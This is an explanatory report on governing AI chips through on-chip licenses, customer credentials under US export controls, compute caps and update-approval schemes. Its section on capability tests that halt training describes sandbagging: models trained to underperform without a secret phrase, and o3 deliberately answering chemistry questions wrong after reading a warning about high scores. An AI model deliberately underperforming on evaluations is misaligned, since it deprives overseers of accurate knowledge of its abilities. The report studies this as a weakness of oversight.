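An owner could divide its chips into two groups so that the list of approved programs applied only where it did little harm. Chips that serve finished models would run only approved programs, in clusters of any size. Research chips would run any program, but only in small clusters and under a cap on training compute. The chips would not have to classify research, but the two groups would need separate signed lists of members and a limit on the traffic between them. Large experiments with new methods would still need individual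 approval, though a few days of review matter less for a run that lasts weeks and costs millions of dollars than for a ten-minute test.

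## Conditions on users, purposes and model capabilities

Much of US export law depends on who uses a chip, what they use it for, and what the seller knew. The law treats a weapons laboratory very differently from a hospital, even though an approved program does the same arithmetic for both.

### The facts that export law depends on

A rule from January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), contains most of these conditions. It allows case-by-case approval of exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, which BIS previously presumed it would refuse. An applicant must certify, among other things, that:

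- the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons
- no military user or company on certain restricted lists will have remote access to them
- the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is at most half the total sent to US customers
- a customer that rents out the chips will not transfer model weights trained on them "to any end user not previously disclosed on the license" without BIS's permission

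The applicant must also list remote customers in China, Russia and six other places, along with customers anywhere whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of a chain of ownership) is headquartered in one of them.

BIS restated the parent-company test on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), "even if the entities themselves are located outside Country Group D:5 or Macau". In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covers products containing the chips.

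The requirement dates from November 2023. A January 2025 rule moved it to another part of the regulations, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements, and exporters asked whether the original requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes Chinese companies receiving advanced chips through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, and officials disputing whether their own policy had left a gap. While officials disagreed about what the rule was, engineers could hardly have programmed it into a chip.

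A small change in ownership can also determine whether restrictions apply to a customer. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. Kharon, which sells data for screening customers, says the rule uses a 50 percent ownership test like the one the US Treasury uses for sanctions. The test adds up the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a cloud customer and another owns 25 percent, the customer is covered. If the second sells 6 percentage points, the total falls to 49 percent and the customer is no longer covered. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold through January 10, 2027.

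The November rule on remote access also depends on what the seller knows. It applies if the seller has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction that the chips will go into a data center above the rule's compute threshold, as Morrison Foerster explains. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, and officials can infer that awareness if a person willfully avoids the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products, so a customer's purpose can decide whether the seller needs a license.

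### Why no on-chip program can settle them

Suppose two companies each rent 100 chips in the same data center in Singapore and fine-tune the same open model on the same data with the same code. One has a parent company in California and the other has a parent company in Shanghai, so the law treats them differently. But everything the guarantee processors can measure is the same in both cases, so any program running on those processors must give the same answer for both companies.

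The legal status of 100 chips may also change over time without any change in what they compute, for example if the Shanghai company buys the Californian one.

Purposes are sometimes a little easier, because some leave traces in the workload. A classifier might recognize the arithmetic of a recommender system, but it couldn't determine whether the business behind it is commercial. Aarne and Petrie consider having a trusted third party supply the missing context, and point out that this party would in effect decide which work the chips may do.

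### Turning a fact into a credential

A signed credential puts that idea into practice. The issuer needs access to company registers, shipping records or the customer's premises, but the chip only has to check a license.

| Condition | Who could check it | What would end the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | A screening firm, from ownership records | A takeover or a change of headquarters |
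| Absence from restricted lists | BIS, which keeps some of the lists | A new listing |
| No military use | A regulator, from a declaration backed by audits | Evidence of military work |
| Sales to China at most half of US sales | BIS, from shipping records | Nothing, since the check happens once, before export |

The chip processes all of these credentials the same way, but they deserve different amounts of trust. A screening firm can usually trace a company's owners, whereas a credential about military use rests on a promise about future behavior, and signing the credential doesn't make that promise more likely to be kept.

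Governments have already vetted chip users in advance without relying on the chips themselves. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* allowed data centers in certain countries to become preapproved buyers. The January 2026 rule gives another model for the issuer. It requires independent laboratories to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chips' performance. A laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it "at any time and for any reason". BIS could accredit firms to screen customers on similar terms.

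### A data center with new customers every day

Consider a data center that rents out 10,000 chips to 500 customers, with about 40 customers leaving and 40 new ones arriving each day. An accredited screening firm could issue the credentials as follows:

1. A new customer creates a secret key and a matching public key, and gives the firm the public key and its ownership records.
2. The firm traces the ownership to the ultimate parent and compares every owner with the restricted lists. It then signs a credential containing the customer's public key, a category and an expiry date.
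3. When the customer rents a chip, the chip sends it a random number. The customer signs the number to prove that it holds the secret key.
4. The chip checks the credential as it would a license and confirms that it may serve customers in that category.
5. When the rental ends or the credential expires, the chip stops the work and erases its memory.

The chip stores the firm's 64-byte public key and one byte for the permitted categories. This fixed-parameter rule stays the same however complicated the ownership test becomes. Categories could also mark the customers whose chips count toward the November threshold.

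A firm signs fewer credentials if it attaches them to customers instead of chips. A firm with 10,000 chips that each changed customers once a day would have to sign 10,000 licenses a day if it licensed every pairing of chip and customer. With customer credentials that last a week, it would sign about 71 renewals and 40 credentials for new customers a day.

The investigations would take far more work than the signatures. If screening a new customer takes four hours, this one data center would need 20 full-time screeners. Most renewals could be automatic, with a person reviewing the customer again only when an ownership register or a restricted list changes.

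The firm would revoke a credential by refusing to renew it. If a company in an embargoed country bought one of the customers, a weekly credential would last another three and a half days on average. For faster revocation, chips could also require a list of canceled credentials signed within the past hour. A list of 1,000 canceled credentials, at 16 bytes each, would take up 16 kilobytes. The list has to expire for the same reason a license does. BIS would probably want the power to cancel any credential itself, as well as a firm's accreditation.

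A credential identifies the holder of a key but not whom the holder works for. A customer with a clean record could rent 500 chips and resell the access to a listed company. Petrie and colleagues include the real beneficiary of a workload among the facts that flexHEG devices can't verify. Investigators need payment records and tips to find a front company, and the credential helps mainly by giving them a name to start from.

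An operator whose chips had recorded a customer's category could hardly claim not to have known it. An operator that relied on a false credential would have some evidence that it took care, though BIS could still point to warning signs it ignored.

### Stopping training when a model passes a test

Conditions on a model's abilities seem better suited to a chip, because the model is inside the enclosure and the chip can run it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could test a model regularly during training and refuse to continue if it exceeded some level of ability. The rule might look like this:

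```
after every TEST_INTERVAL operations of training:
    pause the training and save the weights W
    load the test T and check its signature
    run T on W, with a time limit
    if the score is below THRESHOLD:
        continue training
    otherwise:
        follow FALLBACK (slow down or stop)
```

Only the line that runs the test is difficult, and how difficult depends on the test.

| Test | How the chip would score it | Logic needed |
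|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Compare the answers with a stored key | Fixed code, with questions that an authority can replace |
| Programming or hacking tasks | Run the programs that the model writes and examine the results | General computation |
| Plans for a laboratory experiment | Ask another AI model, or an expert | General computation if the judging model arrives later; an outside fact if only an expert can judge |

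Many dangerous abilities belong in the lower rows. For example, testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it write and run programs that nobody can list when the chip is made. The time limit prevents a program from running forever, but the chip still has to run unfamiliar code safely and determine whether the code succeeded.

A developer could rig even the multiple-choice test. The chip has to run the model to get its answers, and a new kind of model needs new software, which the developer writes and could design to spoil some of the answers. The chip would therefore have to confirm that the software works properly, or accept only models built from a restricted set of operations.

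Computing power is a smaller problem. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text). A test with 1,000 tasks and 100,000 tokens per task would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model with 100 billion weights. A hundred such tests would add 0.002 percent to a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Pausing training for the tests could be a larger burden. If each test took an hour, 100 tests would add about four days to a run that takes 15 days on 100,000 H100s. Testing saved copies on a separate group of chips would avoid most of the delay, but training would continue while the result was pending.

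The developer wants to hide the model's weights from the examiner, and the examiner wants to hide the test questions so that nobody can train a model to fail them. Petrie and colleagues note that a prototype on existing hardware has already kept both secret, revealing only the final result. But a developer who can't inspect the test can't tell whether it is fair, and whoever writes a secret test that can halt training has considerable power over the developer.

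### Models that fail on purpose

If a rule stops training when a model does well on a test, the developer has an incentive to get a low score, and the model might too. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

A developer could train a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't prevent this, because the model doesn't have to recognize the test to perform badly for an examiner who lacks the phrase. After the test, the developer can use the phrase to get the model's full ability back.

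Models have also underperformed without anyone training them to. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 came across a document warning of consequences for models that scored above 50 percent on chemistry questions. In its written reasoning, o3 concluded that it should get some of the answers wrong, and it did. The situation was artificial, but a chip that halts training above a fixed score would create a similar situation in practice.

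Evaluators cannot yet reliably detect deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Methods based only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods based on the models' internal activity were more promising, but the first team could make them give wrong results too.

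Further training worked best at recovering hidden abilities, and one returned after the second team trained a model on a single correct demonstration of the task. A chip enforcing the rule would therefore have to train a copy of the model before each test, using correct solutions to the tasks that the authorities consider dangerous. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't deliberately underperforming, so the rule could halt projects whose developers had hidden nothing. A developer who knew about the training might also find a way to resist it.

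The problem has persisted in newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Rules that require a model to pass a safety test have a similar weakness, because a model may behave well during the test and differently at other times. Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult open problem" to make evaluations robust when developers train models to underperform on them. They think developers might be able to use flexHEG devices to prove they had not done this, but that doing so without revealing their methods would also be very hard. Such a proof would not cover a model like o3, which was not specially trained to underperform.

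An evaluation can still be useful as evidence. Aarne and Petrie suggest interactive tests, in which human examiners question a model while the hardware proves which model is answering. Unlike a fixed threshold, these tests let examiners follow up on suspicious answers. If flexHEG chips were scarce, states could reserve them for such tests of finished models.

### Deploying a model only with its safeguards

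A rule such as "run this model only with this filter", which Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, needs much less logic. The guarantee processors on the training chips encrypt the weights before they leave the chips, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. An authority signs the fingerprints of the weights and of the safeguard software together. Each receiving device checks the signature, decrypts the weights inside its enclosure, and passes every request and answer through the safeguards.

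The check is a fixed-parameter rule, like the one for approved programs. It establishes that the filter is present and that the user hasn't altered it. People have to judge before they sign whether the filter is good enough to stop a clever user from getting help with a weapon.

Controlled deployment could let one state share a model with another. The receiving state could ask questions in private, and the developer would know that nobody could copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Petrie and colleagues imagine making this access irrevocable, so that the receiving state would not depend on the developer's goodwill. But they warn that a model's dangers may emerge long after its release. An expiry date would let the authority withdraw a faulty approval, but it would also make the receiving state dependent again.

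The same mechanism could help enforce the January rule's condition against transferring weights to undisclosed users. A chip could encrypt the weights so that only devices on a signed list can decrypt them. However, the rule applies to users rather than devices, and a user can lend or rent out a listed device. A credential check on the receiving device would narrow this gap.

Aarne and Petrie propose two other substitutes for judging a model's safety. One is a requirement that developers use a minimum amount of compute to supervise each deployed model. A chip could count operations to check that a signed supervisor program runs, say, at least 5 for every 100 the model runs. This would stop competitors from saving money by dropping supervision, but it would not show whether the supervision was any good. The other is a simple detector that blocks certain risky kinds of biological data. It could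 catch data in known formats, but a user might disguise the data before loading it.

### What the flexHEG designers concluded

In Dalrymple's original plan, the devices would have checked every rule themselves. They would have sent nothing to any authority, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that fully automatic rule-checking on the device "appears unlikely to be feasible".

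They gave two main reasons. First, a chip cannot detect malicious intent, and many safety properties are still too poorly defined to test automatically when someone is trying to defeat the test. Authorities would therefore need at least some information from outside the chip, so the plan could not be completely private. Second, the plan required practically flawless hardware and software. Nobody could justify that much trust in a new technology, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a register of owners and locations.

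Researchers may eventually define and measure safety well enough to test for it automatically, but the evidence on sandbagging suggests that better test questions alone will not be enough.

Petrie and colleagues propose combining verification by the devices with other sources of information. The devices would verify technical claims, such as how much compute a model used or which safeguards are running. Inspectors, whistleblowers, financial investigators and intelligence agencies would supply the context needed to tell civilian work from military work. An authority could also audit a developer and then license a particular training run. For early versions, the designers favor using the devices for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, but not for forced updates.

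### The issuer's power

An issuer that approves customers individually can use credentials to punish a critic or favor a friend, whereas a cap on training compute, as Petrie and colleagues observe, applies equally to everyone. The issuer also learns who is renting chips. Front companies and disputed purposes make the problem worse, because the issuer needs discretion to deal with them, and that discretion can hide abuse.

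Having several issuers works well for some treaties but poorly for export controls, because the United States is unlikely to let another government decide whom its own controls cover. Choosing how many governments must approve a customer involves the same trade-off as it does for operating licenses. Governments may also disagree about facts, such as whether a state-owned laboratory is military.

Public records would expose some abuses. Petrie and colleagues point out that a license proves its own existence, but that it is harder to prove that nobody issued one. A state might want such proof to convince a rival that certain chips are idle. Chips could accept only licenses that appear in a public log, which would make any unlogged license useless. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. If the log is a tree of fingerprints, proving that it contains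 a particular license takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, for a million entries, and the code that checks the proof need not change. Outsiders would have to compare copies of the log to make sure that everyone sees the same one.

A log shows whom the issuer approved, but not whom it refused or ignored. To show a pattern of favoritism, applicants would need signed receipts and written reasons for refusals. Publishing customers' names would reveal business relationships, but publishing only fingerprints would make favoritism hard to spot.

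Verification without enforcement limits the issuer's power the most. The chip would record each customer's credential and sign the record, but would not block use. Officials would have to use ordinary penalties, which the customer could contest. According to Petrie and colleagues, this arrangement gives states no new coercive power. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most malicious users are the least likely to care about sanctions, and can hide the chips and stop reporting.

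That weakness matters less for a commercial data center, which has property to lose and will want to buy more chips. The November rule already relies on this, since operators that continue without a license face the threat of "future export restrictions". Signed records and ordinary penalties are probably enough to enforce conditions on customers in most cases. But nobody can recall model weights once they have leaked, so the case for having the chip itself block violations is much stronger there.

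## Combining rules and changing them later

An authority would usually want to combine several of these rules. It might require a license and an approved location for every chip, cap the training compute of large clusters, and exempt approved work from the cap. It would also need a way to revise the policy, because chips stay useful for years and the law changes more often than that. Since October 2022, the United States has changed its main rules on AI chips about once every eight months.

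### A small decision table

Suppose a chip may run only if its license is valid, its location is approved, and at least one of three other conditions is met: its cluster is small, its workload is on the approved list, or the FLOP count in its log is under the cap. The table below sets out this policy. The chip checks the rows from top to bottom and follows the first one that matches. A dash means the answer doesn't matter.

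| License valid? | Location approved? | Cluster small? | Workload approved? | FLOP under cap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | – | Fallback |
| Yes | No | – | – | – | Fallback |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Run |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | Run |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Run |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Fallback |

The five questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and the chip may run in seven of them. An engineer could store the result for each combination as one bit, or four bytes for all 32. By replacing those four bytes, an authority could set any policy that depends only on these five answers, without changing the code that looks up the result. Each extra question doubles the number of bits, so 20 questions would need 131 kilobytes and 30 would need 134 megabytes. Policies with many questions are therefore more compact when stored as rows.

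Nearly all the difficulty is in answering the questions. The license and the approved list need only fixed-parameter checks, but cluster size and the FLOP count need shared records, so the combined policy does too.

A chip can't skip part of a rule just because that part doesn't affect the current result. In a small cluster, for example, the FLOP count doesn't affect whether the chip may run, but the chip still has to keep counting. Otherwise a developer could train a model in a small cluster for months and then move it to a large one with a count of zero.

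### Exceptions and conflicts

An exception is an extra row, and its position determines which conditions it overrides. Suppose the authority wants to let a disaster agency with a signed permit exceed the cap during an emergency. If the permit's row comes first, the permit also overrides the license and location checks. If the row comes third, the permit overrides only the last three conditions.

Conflicts are more likely when several authorities contribute rows. A treaty body might approve a workload while a national regulator has suspended the customer requesting it. The simplest solution is to let any refusal block the workload, but this gives every authority a veto. Software can find conflicts before anyone signs the table by comparing each pair of rows and reporting pairs that apply to the same case but give different results. A table with 100 rows has only 4,950 pairs to compare.

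Laws also contain conflicts, which people resolve by interpretation. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China sets a case-by-case policy for exports to users in China and a presumption of denial for exports to companies headquartered there (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Beijing seems to fit both descriptions. Where the two overlap, "this licensing policy and its requirements will apply", but that sentence comes right after the presumption of denial, so "this" could refer to either policy. BIS presumably meant the case-by-case policy, since the other reading would block most of the sales the rule was supposed to allow. A policy enforced by a chip would have to state the order of precedence explicitly, because a chip can't infer it from context as a lawyer can.

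### When an input is missing

Sometimes a chip can't answer one of the questions, perhaps because a landmark is offline or a crash has damaged the log. It can record the answer as "unknown" and check whether the missing answer affects the result. If the license has expired, the fallback applies wherever the chip is. If the license, location and workload are all approved, the chip may run even if it can't determine the size of its cluster. With three possible answers to each question, there are 243 combinations, and 158 of them give a definite result.

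The other 85 combinations need a default, and the safer one is to assume whichever answer is worse for the owner. The chip would treat an unverified cluster as large and a damaged log as over the cap, at least until a restart cleared its memory. If the chip instead ran whenever the result was uncertain, an owner could create that uncertainty by unplugging a cable or deleting a file.

That default would punish honest owners for ordinary faults. A grace period helps when the fact being checked can't change quickly. A chip that was in an approved location an hour ago can't have gone far, so that result could remain valid for a day. But a day-old record of cluster size is of little use if a developer can connect thousands of chips in a minute.

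Policies that require many inputs fail more often. If a policy requires ten inputs and each is independently missing 0.1 percent of the time, about 1,000 of 100,000 chips will be missing at least one at any moment. Letting a chip meet any one of several conditions makes a policy more robust, since a chip with a damaged log can still do approved work.

### US chip rules as a test of flexibility

The history of US chip controls gives a rough idea of how much a policy might change during a chip's life. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began requiring licenses to send certain AI chips to China. One threshold was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), and another was a minimum speed. The rule also restricted exports for Chinese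 supercomputers and extended the controls on 28 listed Chinese organizations.

The definition of a supercomputer depended partly on physical space. According to KPMG, it covered systems that fit within 41,600 cubic feet and could reach at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) with 64-bit numbers. About 1,500 H100s in a room 20 meters square with a three-meter ceiling would qualify.

In January 2023, a second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the controls to Macau. By October 2023, Nvidia was selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The October 2023 rule removed the transfer-rate threshold, as the National Law Review reported. It also added a measure of speed per unit of chip area, covered more countries, and introduced the test based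 on a company's headquarters.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious, and Morrison Foerster describes it as a tiered, worldwide licensing system with new controls on some model weights. The rule also limited the total TPP that many countries could import. JD Supra lists 18 favored destinations, including the United States. For some shipments to them, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, beyond those destinations. If the TPP exceeded 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

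The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The January 2026 rule then opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule and, along with its new limit on remote access, added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

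The table sorts these changes by what each would have added to a chip that enforced the rules.

| Date | New number or list | New measurement | New logic | Outside fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China restricted | Chip speed; transfer rate | Total computing power in one space | Whether the buyer is a listed organization |
| January 2023 | Macau added | | | |
| October 2023 | Transfer-rate threshold removed; more countries | Speed per unit of chip area | | Headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent |
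| January 2025 | Licenses required worldwide; 18 favored destinations | Compute used to train exported weights | Running total of TPP for each country | Buyer's promise not to pass on chips or access |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule switched off | | | |
| January 2026 | TPP limit of 21,000 | Memory bandwidth | | Ratio of Chinese to US sales; customer screening; case-by-case judgment |
| November 2026 | Five countries added | | Total TPP across linked data centers | Headquarters of remote customers; exemption for recommender systems; exemption for US-owned companies in the five countries |
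| **Total** | **9** | **5** | **3** | **9** |

A chip designed around the October 2022 rule would have faced 21 later changes. New numbers or lists would have been enough for eight of them, including the removal of the transfer-rate threshold, because an authority could have changed the stored limit from 600 to zero. Signed credentials could have been enough for another eight, provided that someone outside the chip established the facts.

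Two of the remaining five changes involve chip area and memory bandwidth, which are on a chip's data sheet. If the manufacturer had stored the whole data sheet on the chip, each change would have needed only a new number and a choice of which entry to compare it with. Storing more facts about a chip than the current rules require would cost almost nothing.

The three remaining changes depend on sums over many chips: the compute used to train a model, the total TPP sent to each country, and the total TPP across linked data centers. BIS could have kept the country totals in its own records, but the other two would have needed shared records. No change on the list would have required a chip to run a program unknown to its designers.

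BIS wrote these rules for exporters, who have data sheets, shipping addresses and statements from customers. It had no reason to write a rule that only a chip could check, so we can infer little from the absence of such rules about what an authority with programmable chips would want. A treaty on AI development would probably focus more on training methods and model abilities, which are harder to express as numbers.

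The count also depends on how one divides up the changes, and it gives adding Macau the same weight as defining linked data centers. It leaves out corrections, as well as rules on memory chips, chipmaking equipment and preapproved data centers. In March 2024, BIS issued a rule to update, correct and clarify its October 2023 controls, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*. On a chip, the equivalent would be a bug fix, which may require new code even when the policy stays the same.

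Withdrawing a rule that chips have already installed can require another update. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters did not have to comply with most of the diffusion rule until May 15, 2025. If chips had installed it in January with that start date, they would have begun enforcing it in May unless another update stopped them. BIS would have had to reissue the old rules under a new version number, because rollback protection prevents owners from reinstalling the previous version.

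### Approving an update

Petrie and Aarne propose checking flexHEG updates in the same kind of way as a license with several signers, with at least *k* of *n* approvers required to sign. New code might need a supermajority, while a change to a stored value within its set range might need only a simple majority. The sketch below adds a version number.

```
when an update U arrives:
    reject U unless U.number > LAST_UPDATE
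    VOTES := number of different approvers with valid signatures on U
    if U changes only stored values
       and every new value is within its RANGE:
        NEEDED := K_VALUES
    otherwise:
        NEEDED := K_CODE
    if VOTES >= NEEDED:
        install U
        LAST_UPDATE := U.number
        EXPIRY := U.expiry
```

Suppose a treaty has 15 approvers, with K_VALUES set to 8 and K_CODE set to 12. The cap on training compute is 10²⁶ FLOP and can range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. After an alarming discovery, eight approvers could quickly lower the cap to 10²⁵. Raising it to 10²⁷ would take twelve because that is outside the range, and replacing the FLOP count with a different kind of test would also take twelve.

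The range needs fixed upper and lower limits. If the treaty instead let each update change the cap by up to 10 percent, eight approvers could cut it to a tenth of its value with 22 updates in a row.

Some stored values are too consequential to change under the lower approval requirement. Changing one bit in the decision table could let unlicensed chips run, and replacing the list of approvers' keys could give someone else control of every chip. Each value therefore needs its own allowed range and required number of signatures, and changing either of these should count as a code change.

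US law already makes some lists easier to change than the rules that refer to them. Under the November 2026 rule, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to its list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Changing how the rule adds up computing power would require another rule.

### Who gets a veto

For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a few major states or blocs should approve updates, and that all of them should have to sign each new ruleset. Smaller states could share one approver. Requiring unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk stop the others from acting on it.

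Voting would be faster, and states could hold different numbers of votes, but a major state would probably insist on having enough votes to block an update alone. If an update needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, Aarne and Petrie put this number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. For example, if an update needs 10 of 15 votes, a state with five can't block it because the other ten votes are enough to pass it. The state would need six, or *n* − *k* + 1.

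Updates could also change the list of approvers. Dalrymple wants this so that one country could start the system and later share control with others without building new chips. But if any 10 of 15 approvers could rewrite the list, they could remove the other five. Requiring each approver's consent to its own removal would prevent this, but the group then couldn't remove a member that had broken the agreement without its consent.

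### How long an update lasts

Signatures prevent owners from installing unauthorized rules but don't make them install new ones. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates good enough for verification, because a chip's signed report identifies the rules it was following. Voluntary updates work less well for enforcement, because an owner who disliked a new rule could keep the old version. A license with a minimum version number would solve this. The rules themselves could also expire.

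In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update specifies how long it lasts, for example three months. If the owner hasn't installed a new update by then, the chip locks or falls back on simpler rules. The first versions might last only a month, so that everyone would soon receive corrections to early mistakes.

A three-month lifetime is shorter than the average of eight months between changes in US policy, but it still lets a state delay a new restriction for up to three months after its rivals adopt it. The approvers could avoid this by setting a common start date at least three months ahead, though they could not do that in an emergency.

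Dalrymple's ten-minute updates would require rules with much shorter lifetimes. If owners can block updates, chips are guaranteed to stop using old rules within ten minutes only if those rules expire by then. The approvers would have to renew the rules 52,560 times a year, mostly without changing them, and an interruption of more than ten minutes would stop the chips. Dalrymple suggests broadcasting the rules and receiving them over a one-way link, so that isolated data centers could stay up to date without sending anything out. This would help with secrecy, but a failed broadcast would still affect every chip that relied on it.

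If the rules expire unless every approver signs an update, any one approver could lock every chip by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips would have a strong reason to refuse, because only its rivals' chips would stop. Some people might welcome this veto because they think AI development should continue only while all the major powers consent.

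Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If an extension needed signatures from two of three approvers, any two could threaten to lock the third one's chips. Signed reports from chips would expose a secret extension, except on chips that the state claimed to have lost. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and blocks conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

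### Baseline rulesets

A permanent baseline ruleset lowers the stakes of all these disputes, because small clusters and approved work could continue after a chip's license or main rules expired. States might then accept majority voting, because a state that lost a vote could keep its existing services running under the baseline. Extensions might also become unnecessary. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states would object to losing frontier research indefinitely.

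The baseline protects owners only if nobody can take it away, which also means nobody can force them to install corrections to it. If it contains a flaw that lets a thousand small clusters work as one large cluster, the flaw will last as long as the chips. An irrevocable approval has the same drawback if the approved model turns out to be dangerous.

Deciding how much the baseline should allow is also hard. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline weakens every other rule, while a very strict one is almost the same as having none. The right level changes over time. Suppose the baseline permits clusters of 16 H100s, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, those 16 chips could do what about 3,900 H100s could do at the start.

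A baseline also needs inputs. A chip that can't verify the size of its cluster can't use the small-cluster exemption, but it can still run approved work, because it checks a workload's signature without outside help. The guarantee is therefore more dependable for approved work than for small clusters.

### Rules that may only loosen

Owners who fear future restrictions might accept a ratchet, which lets updates loosen the rules but never tighten them. If the rules are written as a decision table, a chip can check this exactly by confirming that every combination of answers that allowed it to run under the old rules also allows it to run under the new ones.

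In the example above, dropping the location condition would let the chip run in 14 of the 32 combinations, including the original seven, so the update would pass. Dropping the small-cluster exemption would leave only six, so the chip would reject that update. The check needs about two operations on four-byte numbers. Stored values are also easy to check because a new cap only has to be at least as high as the old one.

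The guarantee holds only if the questions keep their meaning. An update could leave the table unchanged but replace the code that decides whether a cluster is small, so that no cluster counts as small. Proving that the new code permits everything the old code did is much harder, and no method works for all programs.

A ratchet needs no check if updates are voluntary. Aarne and Petrie note that owners would then install only the updates that benefited them. With or without a check, a ratchet prevents authorities from fixing mistakes that favor owners. A security patch, for example, typically blocks something the old code allowed by accident, so a strict ratchet would reject it.

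Authorities usually want to start with light rules and tighten them as evidence of danger grows, which a ratchet prevents. Aarne and Petrie describe one situation where a ratchet might be suitable. After a major AI incident, governments agree that advanced AI is dangerous but not on how dangerous. They pause frontier research and introduce chips that reject all work above a moderate FLOP threshold except specific approved workloads. The first chips go to data centers that serve approved models. Later updates permit more kinds of work, and research gradually resumes on the new chips. Even then, better algorithms could make work below the original threshold dangerous, and the authorities could not lower the threshold.

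### Rules about future rules

A ratchet is one kind of rule about future rules. Dalrymple's original plan relied on another kind, permanent bans on certain updates, which would bind whoever later controlled the signing keys.

Some of these bans are easy to check if the policy is a decision table. For example, to enforce a ban on location rules, the chip could confirm that the result never depends on the location answer, which takes 16 comparisons for a table with five questions. But the policy could not respond to anything its designers had not included in those five questions.

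Broader bans need a formal rule language, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that one can be both general enough and simple enough. The designers would have to define terms such as "phoning home" in it, and permanent firmware would check every update against those definitions.

A ban on "phoning home" can be hard to define. A ban on rules that make a chip send its identity to an authority could miss an update that requires a weekly license, issued in response to a random number from the chip. That rule would not mention identity or location, but the owner would have to contact the authority every week to keep the chip running. A definition broad enough to cover it would also prohibit a common way to stop owners from stockpiling licenses.

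Fairness is harder still to define. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly in one country. The rule wouldn't name the country, and nothing in its code would show that it was discriminatory. The permanent firmware could detect the discrimination only if it had data on who owned which chips.

A simple language can't express some legitimate rules, but a general one allows many ways to achieve a forbidden result without using a forbidden instruction. Even if the designers found a workable language, the governments in charge might choose not to restrict themselves.

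### How programmable the chips should be

Advocates of fully programmable chips argue that little is known about future AI, and that a government that discovers a new danger can't wait years for new hardware. Petrie and Aarne therefore make the ability to run general-purpose logic their first technical requirement. Dalrymple's talk included ideas very different from anything in US export law. One was to limit the world to 50,000 tradable permits for running advanced AI agents, with each agent needing a permit. Another was to keep a powerful model unusable until its developer had shared access with every party to an agreement. A designer who planned only for numerical limits and country lists would probably not have provided for either rule.

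Programmability also makes the chips harder to audit, because auditors would have to examine each new version of the code, possibly within days. If they are too slow, governments must either delay an urgent rule or accept code that nobody has checked properly.

A minimal design would include a small set of permanent checks, stored values, and perhaps a decision table. Testers could try all 243 combinations of answers in the example, but they would also have to test the code that produces the answers. This design could also be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG deployed at scale by 2027, ahead of the data centers that may still be in use when AI becomes much more powerful. They expect software and firmware changes to arrive fastest, but these rely on the limited physical security of existing chips. Such an update could more realistically add a simple license check than a system for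 analyzing arbitrary workloads.

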